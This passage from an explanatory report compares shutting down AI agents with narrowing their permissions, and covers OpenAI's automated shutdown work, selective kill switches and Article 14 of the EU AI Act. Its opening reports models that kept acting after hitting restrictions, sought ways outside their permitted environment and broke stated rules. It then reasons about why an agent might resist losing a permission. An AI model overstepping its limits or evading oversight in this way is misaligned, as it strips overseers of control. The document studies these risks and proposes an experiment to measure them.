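The closest evidence concerns limits that were in place from the start, so it doesn't show how an agent reacts when it loses a permission it was already using. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its permitted environment. In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues described earlier, models also broke stated rules in many of the runs where they couldn't otherwise finish the task.

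Narrowing an agent's permissions could plausibly lead to more or less resistance than stopping it. An agent that can still finish its task has less reason to resist a restriction than a shutdown. But if the task depends on the lost permission, the agent has much the same reason to resist, and it is still running with its remaining access.

An experiment could settle much of this question by dividing identical runs into three groups at the same point in the task. Agents in the first group would learn that a shutdown was coming, those in the second would lose one permission, and those in the third would continue unchanged. Researchers could then count how often agents in each group tried to get around the overseer's decision. Varying whether the lost permission was essential to the task would also help.

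### Automated shutdown and the law

Companies that build the most capable models are putting much of their effort into stopping agents faster. *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that OpenAI described this work in a letter to two members of the US House of Representatives. Axios quotes the company's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

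According to OpenAI's technical report, the company is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it alerts don't respond within a short time. It is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or evaluation. These plans fit the cost example, since stopping an evaluation usually has little downside and a capable model could do a great deal of harm while responders are asleep.

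Some products sold as kill switches are selective. According to Axios, an operator using MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's entire account. Like narrowing permissions, halting one request or session lets other work continue, but the agent may keep the permission it misused.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, intervene in their operation or interrupt them. The Act mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Narrowing an agent's permissions could reasonably count as intervening, but a provider that offered no way to stop its system would take a legal risk.

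An ordinary bookkeeping agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. But a "safe state" is still a useful standard for it. For example, the agent would need to halt without leaving a payment half-recorded.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, notes that since August 2026 the EU has also been able to order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. This power is much blunter because an order would affect everyone in the EU who uses the model, including companies whose own agents had done nothing wrong.
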